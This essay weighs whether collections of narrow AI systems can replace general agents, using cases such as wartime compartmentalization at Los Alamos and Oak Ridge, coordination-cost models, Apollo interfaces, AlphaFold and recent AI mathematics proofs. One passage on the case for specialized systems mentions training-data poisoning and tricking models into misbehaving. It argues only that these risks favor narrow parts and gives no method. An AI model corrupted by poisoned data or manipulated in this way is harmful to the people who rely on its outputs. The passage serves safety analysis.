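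Frankel had been gone since January and the new multipliers had arrived even earlier, yet the group finished nothing in March, so those two changes weren't enough by themselves. If the lecture came just before the improvement, it probably mattered. But Archer says only that the lecture was "probably" in April, apparently because no simulations were completed in March. He seems to have inferred the date from the improvement, so the timing is poor evidence that the lecture had an effect. Archer's description of the lecture also cites Feynman's own reminiscences, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Feynman's nine bad months fit the period between the machines' arrival in April 1944 and his takeover. He seems to leave out the next three months, when he was in charge and the group was still slow.

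The best evidence that understanding helped is a method the operators invented for correcting errors. At first, when a machine made a mistake or somebody put in a wrong number, the group had to go back and repeat the work. Then the operators noticed that an error on one card affected only the nearby cards in the next cycle, and spread a little farther in each cycle after that. So they took a small deck of about 10 cards around the error and recomputed only those, while the full deck of 50 went on circulating with the error in it. The small deck went around faster, and when it caught up, they put the corrected cards back into the full deck. They did this on an urgent calculation just before the first bomb test, while Feynman was away after his wife's death. When he came back and saw cards in three colors, he mistakenly thought they were breaking his rule about doing only one problem.

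An operator might have spotted the pattern from the numbers alone, but knowing what the numbers stood for would have made it much easier. The lecture complicates the comparison because it supplied both the purpose and some theory. The operators learned that they were helping to win the war and that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy. The speedup has little bearing on AI if it came mostly from working nights, which was a matter of morale. But if it came mostly from inventions, it depended on understanding and on a general ability to turn understanding into a better procedure, which the card sorter lacked.

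These were also unusual workers. Many belonged to an Army unit with the highest average score on the Army's classification test, and one, John Kemeny, later co-invented the programming language BASIC. Archer's list of operators includes women, though Feynman remembers "clever boys from high school". Their supervisor was Naomi Livesay, a mathematician whom Feynman leaves out of his story. She, Nelson and Feynman understood the whole calculation, and the physicists who used the results knew how it fitted into the design of the bomb.

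### The Oak Ridge storage hazard

The most worrying of the three cases comes only from Feynman's account. Staff at Oak Ridge needed to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and kept getting it wrong even though Los Alamos sent instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and see for himself. The Army objected that this would spread information between the sites, but he went. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

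The Army had thought about this danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and believed the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But it didn't know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at causing the reaction. In water, a much smaller amount could start a reaction and kill people nearby with radiation. Feynman says less than a tenth as much, then corrects himself to a hundredth.

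Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together, one for solutions and one for dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found that conditions there were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stored in large lots in one room, but not the many boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, but a storekeeper who knew only his own room had no reason to think about that.

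A colonel wanted Feynman to give the Oak Ridge staff safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood how the reaction worked. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. After Feynman's explanation, Oak Ridge set up groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plants.

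Feynman came back a few months later to check the design of a new plant. The engineers said that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous buildup. He couldn't read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol that might have been a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and concluded that it would be dangerous. His choice of symbol had been lucky, but the engineers now knew enough to recognize the danger once he asked.

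The Oak Ridge staff mainly lacked theory. Most of them also didn't know the purpose of their work, but knowing it would not have prevented their mistake, because the Army officers who knew about the bomb made the same one. Nobody had all the information about the hazard. The scientists at Los Alamos knew about neutrons, the staff at Oak Ridge knew where the boxes were, and the Army had discouraged the two groups from talking. Groves's rule had removed much of the overlap in knowledge that, in Polanyi's account, lets scientists check their neighbors' work.

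Segrè's visit also bears on the component claim. He came to correct the uranium measurements, and he found the hazard because he understood the other things he saw at the plant. A narrow system for checking measurements would have corrected them without flagging the green liquid, and one for nuclear safety could have caught the problem only if someone had already realized that the plant needed it.

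Feynman's account may not be entirely reliable. He told the story decades later to an audience he was trying to amuse, and the printed talk contains mistakes, such as giving the decimal for 1/243 as that of 1/273. The physics of slow neutrons is sound, though, and the hazard and the remedy are both plausible. The conversations are probably less reliable. Feynman may also have been too pessimistic about rules, since the calutron operators were very good at following rules they didn't understand.

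### Which work survived confinement

The calutron operators' rules covered the same panel every day, and a bad reading appeared on the dial in front of them. A rule for storing uranium has to cover boxes in the next room and pipes that nobody has built yet, and a dangerous arrangement may look normal until it kills someone. Withholding the purpose worked for running calutrons and for long calculations, where people who knew more had already settled the procedure and could deal with exceptions. It failed for uranium storage, and apparently for measuring the samples even with written instructions. The computing group could still do its calculations without knowing their purpose, but it seems to have been much worse at improving its methods.

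Nobody tried limiting each physicist to one piece of the bomb's design, which was the hardest work, because Oppenheimer thought this would fail. He was an able director, but his judgment was never tested, so we can't make the most useful comparison, between Los Alamos and a similar laboratory where each physicist knew only one piece.

The evidence therefore favors narrow systems for a large share of the project's labor, probably most of the hours that people spent at dials and calculators. It is much less encouraging about deciding what each job should include. Groves wanted each person to understand his own part thoroughly, and at Oak Ridge that part should have included how water affects neutrons. The Army left this out because the people who decided what the staff needed to know were unaware of it themselves.

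## Whether joining the pieces takes a broad mind

The Army's most dangerous mistake at Oak Ridge was about what one of the jobs should include. Deciding what each job includes is part of integration, which Drexler treats as one more specialty. Ngo expects that whatever combines the services will need a broad understanding of the world. In Hanson's terms, Drexler and Ngo disagree about whether integration is itself one large lump.

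If the work of joining the pieces can also be divided into narrow tasks, the component claim may be true. Otherwise, a collection of narrow systems needs at least one part or person that isn't narrow.

### What coordination costs

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), the economists Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists, which grows with their number, limits how far people specialize. Adam Smith thought the limit was the size of the market, since a village can't keep a full-time pin cutter busy. But a large city has many pediatricians with much the same skills, so something else must stop them from dividing up the childhood diseases. Becker and Murphy also use coordination costs to explain why the pin factories in Smith's England didn't combine and split the work more finely.

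In their model, making a product takes many tasks, and leaving any of them undone ruins the product. A team of *n* people shares the tasks equally. Each person spends some time learning and the rest working, and a skill repays the learning better if its owner uses it all day. The gain per person, *B*, therefore rises with *n*, but so does the coordination cost per person, *C*. Each member's net output is

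*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*),

where *H* is the general knowledge that workers have. The best team size is the one at which a further member would add as much to the cost as to the gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 10√*n* and the cost is 0.5*n*, or 0.25*n* if somebody finds a way to halve it.

| Team size | Gain per member | Net output at cost 0.5*n* | Net output at cost 0.25*n* |
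|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 43.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 400 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

At the higher coordination cost, the best team has 100 members and yields 50 per member. A team of 400 would lose its whole gain to coordination. At the lower cost, the best team has 400 members and yields 100 per member. Halving the cost therefore raises the best team's total output from 5,000 to 40,000, mostly because much finer specialization becomes worthwhile.

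Some of the problems Becker and Murphy list come from conflicts of interest. People shirk when they get only a small share of the output, or hold up the others to get a larger one. Narrow programs that don't seek a share of the output would do neither. But the list also includes misleading messages and badly coordinated tasks, which could be worse among narrow programs because they may not detect that a request is garbled.

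The model subtracts the cost of joining the pieces but doesn't describe who joins them, so it can't show whether a narrow system could. Becker and Murphy's examples are more helpful. Pediatricians mostly stay general because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Drexler's matching program would have a similar problem with a request that describes only a fever and a rash.

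If historians each studied only a few years, they would have to consult one another constantly, because events depend on what came before. They avoid much of this by choosing longer, more self-contained periods. The work needed to combine specialists' findings therefore depends partly on how they divide the subject.

In law and economics, some people take degrees in both subjects, so two specialists don't have to explain things to each other. Joint degrees are less common in health economics, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment than a law degree. So people rely on one broad mind when it is easy enough to train in both fields, and otherwise on a team. Large language models have made broad systems much easier to build, so companies may use them to join the pieces even where narrow systems could manage it.

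### A model with coordinators in it

*Organizing Intelligence*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced mosaic intelligence, gives every worker a coordination score as well as task skills. Its main example is an economy of 14 people:

| Role | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

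A firm's competence, *L*, is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing skills, which is low if either skill is low. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. Three coders and three writers together average 5 in both skills, which gives a competence of 5. If the firm has *m* members and their average coordination score is *c*, each member produces

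*L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1).

The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues, which keeps growing if *c* is below 1. The best firm size is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, or six members when *c* is 0.75.

The 12 specialists produce the most, 165.3 in total, when split into two mixed firms of six. A single firm of 12 would produce 158.9. Adding one coordinator to each small firm raises the best size to seven and the total to 182.0. The coordinators would score lowest in the economy on any test of coding or writing, and would earn only 0.70 working alone. Inside the firms they earn 2.41, which is still less than the specialists' 4.15.

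Under the formula for the best size, a firm whose members had an average *c* of 0.97 would do best with about 57 members, and one with an average of 0.99 would do best with about 174. Above the threshold of *c* = 1 there is no best size, because every new member makes the others more productive. *Organizing Intelligence* calls an AI system above this threshold "supercooperative". In a large enough market, one giant firm of such systems would take over almost all production.

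In this model, better coding and writing don't change the best firm size, because they multiply the output of large and small firms by the same factor. In Becker and Murphy's model, they increase the best size. If the gain in the earlier illustration doubled to 20√*n* and the cost stayed at 0.5*n*, the best team would grow from 100 members to 400. The models differ because Becker and Murphy subtract a coordination cost that doesn't depend on skill, whereas in *Organizing Intelligence* a badly coordinated firm loses a proportion of what it could have made. If *Organizing Intelligence* is closer to the truth, making each AI system more skilled won't by itself make large teams of them worthwhile.

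Copies of one AI model have advantages that could help them cross the threshold. They have the same internal representations, can pass one another their complete working state, and have no careers to protect. But *Organizing Intelligence* predicts that early general AI will still face limits, because agents lose context when they hand over work, pursue conflicting aims and fail to check results properly. It cites measurements in which doubling a team of current agents raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent. Copies also have the same weaknesses. Seven copies of a system with a coding skill of 9 and a writing skill of 1 still average 9 and 1, so together they are no more competent than one copy.

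The example assumes that its coordinators are very bad at everything except coordination, which is why it seems to favor Drexler. *Organizing Intelligence* represents coordination by its effect on how well a firm grows, without modeling what coordinators do. A real coordinator who could barely read code might not notice that the manual describes a button the programmers had removed.

Another assumption that favors Drexler's critics is that every member helps join the work, so the model averages coordination scores over all of them. If the six specialists in a seven-member firm had coordination scores of zero, as very narrow programs might, the average would fall to about 0.14 even with an excellent coordinator, and output per member would fall from 13.0 to about 3.4 by the paper's formula. But a program may not need any coordination skill if somebody has specified exactly what it will receive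 and what it must return, and the model leaves out this way of joining work.

### Why researchers became narrower

People have become more specialized partly because there is more to learn. The economist Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that the stock of knowledge grows, while every inventor is born without any of it. Later generations must therefore study longer, learn a smaller share of what is known, or both.

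Jones tested this with 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. He left teams out of this measure because an inventor can enter a new field by joining someone who already knows it.

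Jones also estimated how much knowledge each invention drew on by measuring the chain of earlier patents behind it. Patents with larger chains had larger teams, and solo inventors in those areas switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But the age at first patent hardly varied between fields. Jones argues that people won't enter a field that takes much longer to learn unless it pays more, so they learn a smaller share of the knowledge in fields that have more of it.

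The age figures are less certain than the others. Jones got them by matching inventors' names and zip codes to a public website of birth dates, which gave him a non-random sample of about 56,000 inventors. His measure of specialization covers only solo inventors who patented again within three years. The growth in team size is better supported, since it appeared in all 36 technological categories he examined.

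His own example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, but Federico Faggin did. None of them could have done the whole job, but Hoff and Mazor had to understand enough about chips to see what they were missing. Someone who could do only Hoff's part might have stopped when it was finished.

In Becker and Murphy's model, people specialize because concentrating on narrower work makes them more productive. In Jones's model, breadth produces more ideas, but people give it up because learning takes up so much of their lives. Developers can copy a trained AI model without repeating the training, so AI systems may not face this limit. To the extent that Jones is right, human specialization is therefore weaker evidence that AI systems ought to be narrow.

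### How many authors do the conceptual work

Patents list the inventors without saying what each one did, but many scientific journals ask authors to state their contributions. These statements provide a rough record of how teams divide the work. In *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann compared the statements from 12,964 articles. They found that in larger teams, a higher proportion of members took part in only a few activities, and some in only one. Many teams also seemed to break common authorship guidelines, which require every author to do both conceptual and empirical work, so large teams apparently don't demand that breadth of everyone.

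Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, analyzed 89,575 author contribution statements from four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They grouped the 25 most common activities by how often the same person did them. Conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing formed one group, which they called leading. The other activities, such as collecting data, purifying samples and commenting on drafts, were support. On average, about 40 percent of a paper's authors did any leading.

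The share who did the conceptual work was probably smaller, because an author who only helped write the paper also counts as a leader. Still, most of these teams didn't rely on a single person with an overview or need everyone to have one.

Xu and colleagues then trained a program to estimate the share of leaders on 16.4 million other papers. Its estimates were only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.66 on papers where they knew the true share. Teams with a higher share of leaders produced more unusual combinations of topics and had more influence in the long run. Teams with a lower share more often developed existing ideas and got more citations in the first ten years. The pattern held when the same scientists moved between the two kinds of team, even after they allowed for team size. Xu and colleagues caution that the cause is unclear. For example, a bold project may attract people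 who insist on helping to design it.

If the pattern is causal, a few people with an overview are enough to extend a known line of work, but new directions benefit from having more such people. A collection with one broad coordinator and many narrow parts would then be at a disadvantage in pursuing new directions. Contribution statements are only indirect evidence about such a collection, because the people in supporting roles are general agents.

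### Wires, boards and canisters in the Apollo program

Some 400,000 people worked on NASA's Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Boeing, North American and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket. North American also built the command module, which brought the crew home, and Grumman built the lunar module, which took two of them to the Moon's surface. Where two pieces met, NASA and the contractors wrote documents specifying what had to match, such as dimensions, voltages and signals. Grumman's engineers could change a great deal inside the lunar module without studying the rocket, as long as they kept to these documents.

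George Low, who took over the spacecraft program in 1967, later wrote that only about 100 wires connected the rocket to the spacecraft. One person could therefore understand the whole connection and work out how a change on either side would affect the other. He thought that ten times as many wires might have required a hundred times as many people. As with the historians' choice of periods, dividing the work in a good place made the pieces easy to join.

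In 1962, NASA made a much larger choice about where to divide a system. It had considered landing one big spacecraft on the Moon and flying it home. It decided instead to leave the command module in orbit around the Moon and send down a smaller craft, which wouldn't need a heat shield because it would never return to Earth. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, had campaigned for this plan against colleagues who thought docking two spacecraft so far from Earth was too dangerous.

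To choose between the plans, NASA had to weigh fuel, rocket size, guidance, the danger to the crew and President Kennedy's deadline. NASA would have had trouble assigning this choice to specialists on the existing parts, because each plan required different parts, and nobody could specialize in the lunar module until someone had decided to build one.

Engineers constantly wanted to change the design even after it was settled. Low chaired a board that met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. The board included the heads of engineering, flight operations and the astronaut office, along with managers from the contractors. No member knew everything about the spacecraft, and the board didn't depend on any one of them, but each had a broad enough view to ask what a new hatch would do to the flight plan.

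In 1970, an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 exploded on the way to the Moon because of a mismatch between parts and equipment. NASA's review board found that the thermostat switches on the tank's heaters were rated for 28 volts, but the ground equipment at the launch site supplied 65. North American had told the tank's maker about the higher voltage in 1965, but the maker didn't change the switches, and none of the organizations noticed. During a test before launch, the switches failed and the heaters damaged the insulation inside the tank. A simple program that compared every part's rating with every supply voltage would have caught the mismatch, so in this case a narrow system could have joined the pieces better than people did.

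The same flight had a mismatch that such a program would have ignored. The command module cleaned its air with square canisters and the lunar module with round ones, which didn't matter as long as each craft used its own. After the explosion, three men had to live in a lunar module built for two, and its round canisters would have run out before they got home. Engineers on the ground worked out how to attach the square ones using hoses, plastic bags, cardboard and tape. The documents hadn't required the canisters to fit because nobody had expected one craft to need the other's.

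### When fixed interfaces are enough

Fixed interfaces work well when people have already found a good way to divide the work and know what passes between the parts. Narrow systems can then do much of the joining by comparing voltages, measuring gaps and running tests. The card machines at Los Alamos worked this way. Uranium storage didn't meet the second condition, because neutrons passed between two rooms that nobody had thought of as connected.

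When people are still looking for the right division, or when the parts affect one another in unexpected ways, somebody needs an overview. A defender of the component claim could try to divide this work too. One system could propose ways to divide a project, a second could simulate each result, and a third could compare the costs. This could work for a new version of a familiar aircraft, because engineers have decades of records showing what the simulation must include. In 1962 nobody had such records for a flight to the Moon, and much of the work was finding out what mattered.

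A broad overview is not quite the same as general agency, though. A system could know a great deal about spacecraft and still be narrow, like Drexler's translation service. After enough similar flights, it might do nearly all the work of joining the pieces. General agents would be needed mainly for the first flights and for noticing when a later flight was different.

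## What specialists without general intelligence have achieved

The operators at Oak Ridge and the engineers at Grumman had general intelligence, as all human workers do, so only narrow machines provide a direct test of the component claim. Most of these machines do tasks like cutting slats or adding numbers, but a few AI tools have done work that counts as science.

AlphaFold, the program that Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about, has the best-studied record. It only predicts protein structures, and two of its makers won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2024.

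### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape is hard. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), measuring a single protein's shape can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

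A computer also cannot try every shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes per second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, more than 10¹⁶ times the age of the universe.

AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids in one protein, along with the matching sequences from related organisms. The related sequences give clues to the shape because two amino acids that are far apart on the chain but tend to change together from species to species are probably close together once the chain folds. AlphaFold outputs a position in space for each amino acid and a score for how reliable that position is. The output doesn't include what the protein does, which diseases it matters for or what experiment to try next.

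Since 1994, programs like this have competed every two years in a contest called CASP. The organizers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and the contestants predict them from the sequences. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program puts close enough to the right position, and the judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Up to 2016, the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2, which could never learn checkers, averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

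### What people supplied

People had defined the problem decades earlier in a form that suits a machine unusually well, with one kind of input, one kind of output and an answer that scientists can measure in a laboratory.

Researchers had also produced the examples that AlphaFold learned from. By Hill and Stein's count, they have published about 130,000 unique protein structures since the 1970s. At $100,000 each, that is about $13 billion worth of measurements. The structures are in one public database partly because journals have required authors to deposit them there since the 1990s. AlphaFold needed this database to learn to predict protein shapes, including those of proteins that resemble nothing in it.

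The contest was a human contribution too. For 26 years it gave every group a comparable score, and the answers were secret, so nobody could adjust a program to fit them. Without it, DeepMind would have found it harder to measure its progress and much harder to convince biologists.

People also had to find uses for AlphaFold's predictions. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, that fertilization requires, but didn't know how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. Based on this prediction, Pauli's team hypothesized that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognizes Bouncer, then confirmed it with experiments.

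A narrow system could perhaps have tested every sperm protein for a fit with every other. But Pauli's team had already found Bouncer, so they knew why such a fit would matter. Researchers could have had the structure of Tmem81 in a database for years without learning anything about fertilization from it.

### What changed in the laboratory

DeepMind published 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and had published more than 200 million a year later. These predictions do not appear to have replaced measurement. Hill and Stein looked at 61,638 measured structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and early 2024, and found that the rate of deposits had hardly changed. They caution that continuing to measure at this rate may not be efficient, since scientists with tenure may simply prefer to keep doing what they trained for.

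AlphaFold made it easier to determine protein structures experimentally. To work out a structure from X-ray data, researchers often start with the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits. Unusual proteins often had no known similar structure. AlphaFold's predictions can now serve as the starting point, and the use of starting structures rose sharply for these proteins.

Other research moved toward previously obscure proteins. Hill and Stein used a list of about 570,000 important proteins, only 8 percent of which had a measured structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added much more information about the unsolved proteins than about the solved ones, so the two groups could be compared. Research on the previously unsolved proteins, excluding papers on structure itself, rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the others. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*,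 a digest of the study, puts the gain at more than 35 percent by 2024.

Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more favorable finding, that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 percent more novel experimental structures. The finding comes from the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which describes its results as associations. That figure covers only users and novel structures, while Hill and Stein count the output of the whole field. The users may also have been more productive to begin with. Hill and Stein mention another study in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

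In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 measured protein structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. AlphaFold seems to have changed which proteins structural biologists measure more than how many they measure.

People had the highest hopes for drug research. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so an early step is to test which molecules stick to it. Hill and Stein found no increase in such tests on the previously unsolved proteins. Their estimate is noisy, and companies keep much of this work secret, but they suggest a plausible explanation, which is that researchers need a reason to block a protein before they look for a molecule that blocks it. With HIV, researchers first showed that the virus couldn't reproduce without a certain enzyme. That gave structural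 biologists a reason to measure the enzyme's shape, which they reported in 1989, and chemists then designed molecules to fit it. Regulators approved the first such drug in 1995. AlphaFold lets researchers find a protein's shape with very little effort, but they still have to learn first whether blocking that protein would be useful.

Protein structure is also a field where a narrow model still appears to lead. Google DeepMind counts more than 200,000 papers whose methods use elements of AlphaFold 2. Even the general model in Biomni, the biomedical system that Drexler describes, relies on specialized tools. This evidence for AlphaFold's lead comes from what biologists use, because the studies from 2026 compare AlphaFold with measurements, not with large language models.

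### Specialized and general systems in mathematics

Mathematics has had something closer to a direct contest, and the specialized systems lost their lead within a year.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives talented high school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on that year's problems: AlphaGeometry 2, which did only geometry, and AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Together they solved four problems, and their 28 points would have earned a silver medal. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

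AlphaProof, too, was only partly narrow. It started from a language model, and DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, to translate a large library of practice problems into Lean.

In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that it had the same time limits as the students and no internet or other tools, and that three former Olympiad winners graded its proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes Alexander Wei, one of the model's developers, as saying that they had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Google DeepMind also switched to a general-purpose model in 2025, entering a version of Gemini that scored 35 as well.

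The problems change every year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. More importantly, the 2025 models took the problems in English and answered in ordinary mathematical prose, so they didn't need translators to connect each question to the specialist that could answer it, as the 2024 systems had.

General models then began to produce research results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems, all from an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. Finding the solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports Meta's claim that mathematicians solved five open problems with help from its Muse Spark model, using the ordinary chat window.

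### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other subjects. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

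If the model were a mathematics specialist, this could be the largest achievement of any narrow system. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes it only as an "internal frontier model", but several details suggest that it is a general model. OpenAI measures the computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro (about three for the average result), wants to release the model to scientists, and writes of testing its internal models on other sciences too. The August results also came from a general model. Until OpenAI clarifies which kind of model this is, the manuscripts are poor evidence about narrow systems.

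How the model worked is also uncertain. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that people should treat this as unverified until they can repeat it with the model.

It is unclear how much of the mathematics is correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA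 entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. International Business Times reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians hasn't endorsed the results, so Engadget's statement that the group had confirmed them seems to be mistaken.

Even a Lean proof may not verify the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof attached. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

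Perhaps no human can follow some of the work. The October release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had made his own research easier, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof (72news.ru, *FT*, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

### A proof that a narrow program checked

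People have checked a later result much more thoroughly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed it with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations from the Lean community certified the proof the next day. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Sutherland ran the check on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications.

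By Alpöge's account, he steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. So two general agents, a human and an AI, did the creative work, and the narrow system was the proof checker. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody fully understands it yet. The checker could still go through all of it, although it does nothing except check steps.

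This supports the knowledge claim more strongly than Read's pencil did, because somebody understood each part of the pencil, while there may be parts of this proof that nobody understands. But a checker can't verify that a theorem is the one mathematicians care about, so other tools had to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched the one in Lean's shared library. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created, much as AlphaFold builds on people's measurements.

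### The case for specialized systems

General models may do best at mathematics and still be a bad choice for many jobs. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialized systems mainly because they are safer and easier to check.

They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks. A model with trillions of parameters that only recommends videos is therefore specialized, and so is a large company that sells one service, whatever work it does internally. This standard for specialization is much looser than the component claim requires, because a role-bound agent could meet it.

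El-Mhamdi and colleagues begin with the arguments against specialization. Doing one small task all day bores people and damages their health, but this doesn't apply to programs. A stronger argument comes from Stein's paradox in statistics. For three or more unrelated quantities, each with its own set of data, a method that uses all the data for every estimate can always beat separate estimates in expected total error. They answer that treating this as proof that general learners must do better than specialists ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. The result also concerns only the total error, so one of the estimates may get worse.

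Data safety is central to their own case. A general model learns from an enormous mixture of web pages, which makes it hard to spot pages planted to corrupt it. More parameters give such an attacker more opportunity, and a model that accepts long and varied instructions gives people more ways to trick it into misbehaving.

Specialized parts are also easier to study. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, does so little that experts have been able to examine it for decades, and nearly all modern software relies on it. Engineers can also withhold whatever a specialized part doesn't need. If a translation program can't access the internet or the computer's files, an attacker who takes it over gains much less. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that even a confined program can do harm when other programs or people act on its output without checking it.

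The economic argument for narrow tools is Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that a weaker worker is still worth employing where its disadvantage is smallest. Suppose a general model were slightly better than AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes and far better at planning experiments. If the general model's time were scarce, a laboratory would get more done by using it to plan experiments and leaving the shapes to AlphaFold. This is a good reason to expect narrow tools to stay in use, but only while general models remain expensive to run.

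None of these arguments shows that narrow systems could manage without general agents. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that many tasks, such as translating or drafting email, are too hard to specify completely. They also warn against specializing parts so finely that they become useless when circumstances change. They say the challenge is to determine who, or what program, decides each part's specialty, but they leave this large part of integration unresolved.

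### Who joined the parts

In one sense, narrow parts have produced every result ever obtained from a computer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that any computation is in principle a combination of very simple fixed operations, such as those of the circuits on a chip. If circuits count as parts, the component claim is true but trivial, because Claude runs on circuits too. The claim is informative only if the parts are whole systems like AlphaFold and no general agent arranges them.

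By that standard, none of these results supports it. Biologists applied AlphaFold to the questions it helped answer, and people translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof. The August results and the Riemann proof came from general models, and the 722 manuscripts probably did too. If OpenAI is right that a single agent wrote almost every manuscript, there was little work to join together, so the manuscripts would be weak evidence about collections of narrow systems even if the model turned out to be narrow.

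Narrow programs may have come closest to doing science without general intelligence in measuring protein structures. One program predicts a structure and another adjusts it to fit the X-ray data. The second program doesn't depend on how the first one works, because both use coordinates in an agreed format. Such a chain could process thousands of proteins unsupervised. But people still choose the proteins, grow the crystals and build the chain, and it produces measurements rather than a theory or a vaccine.

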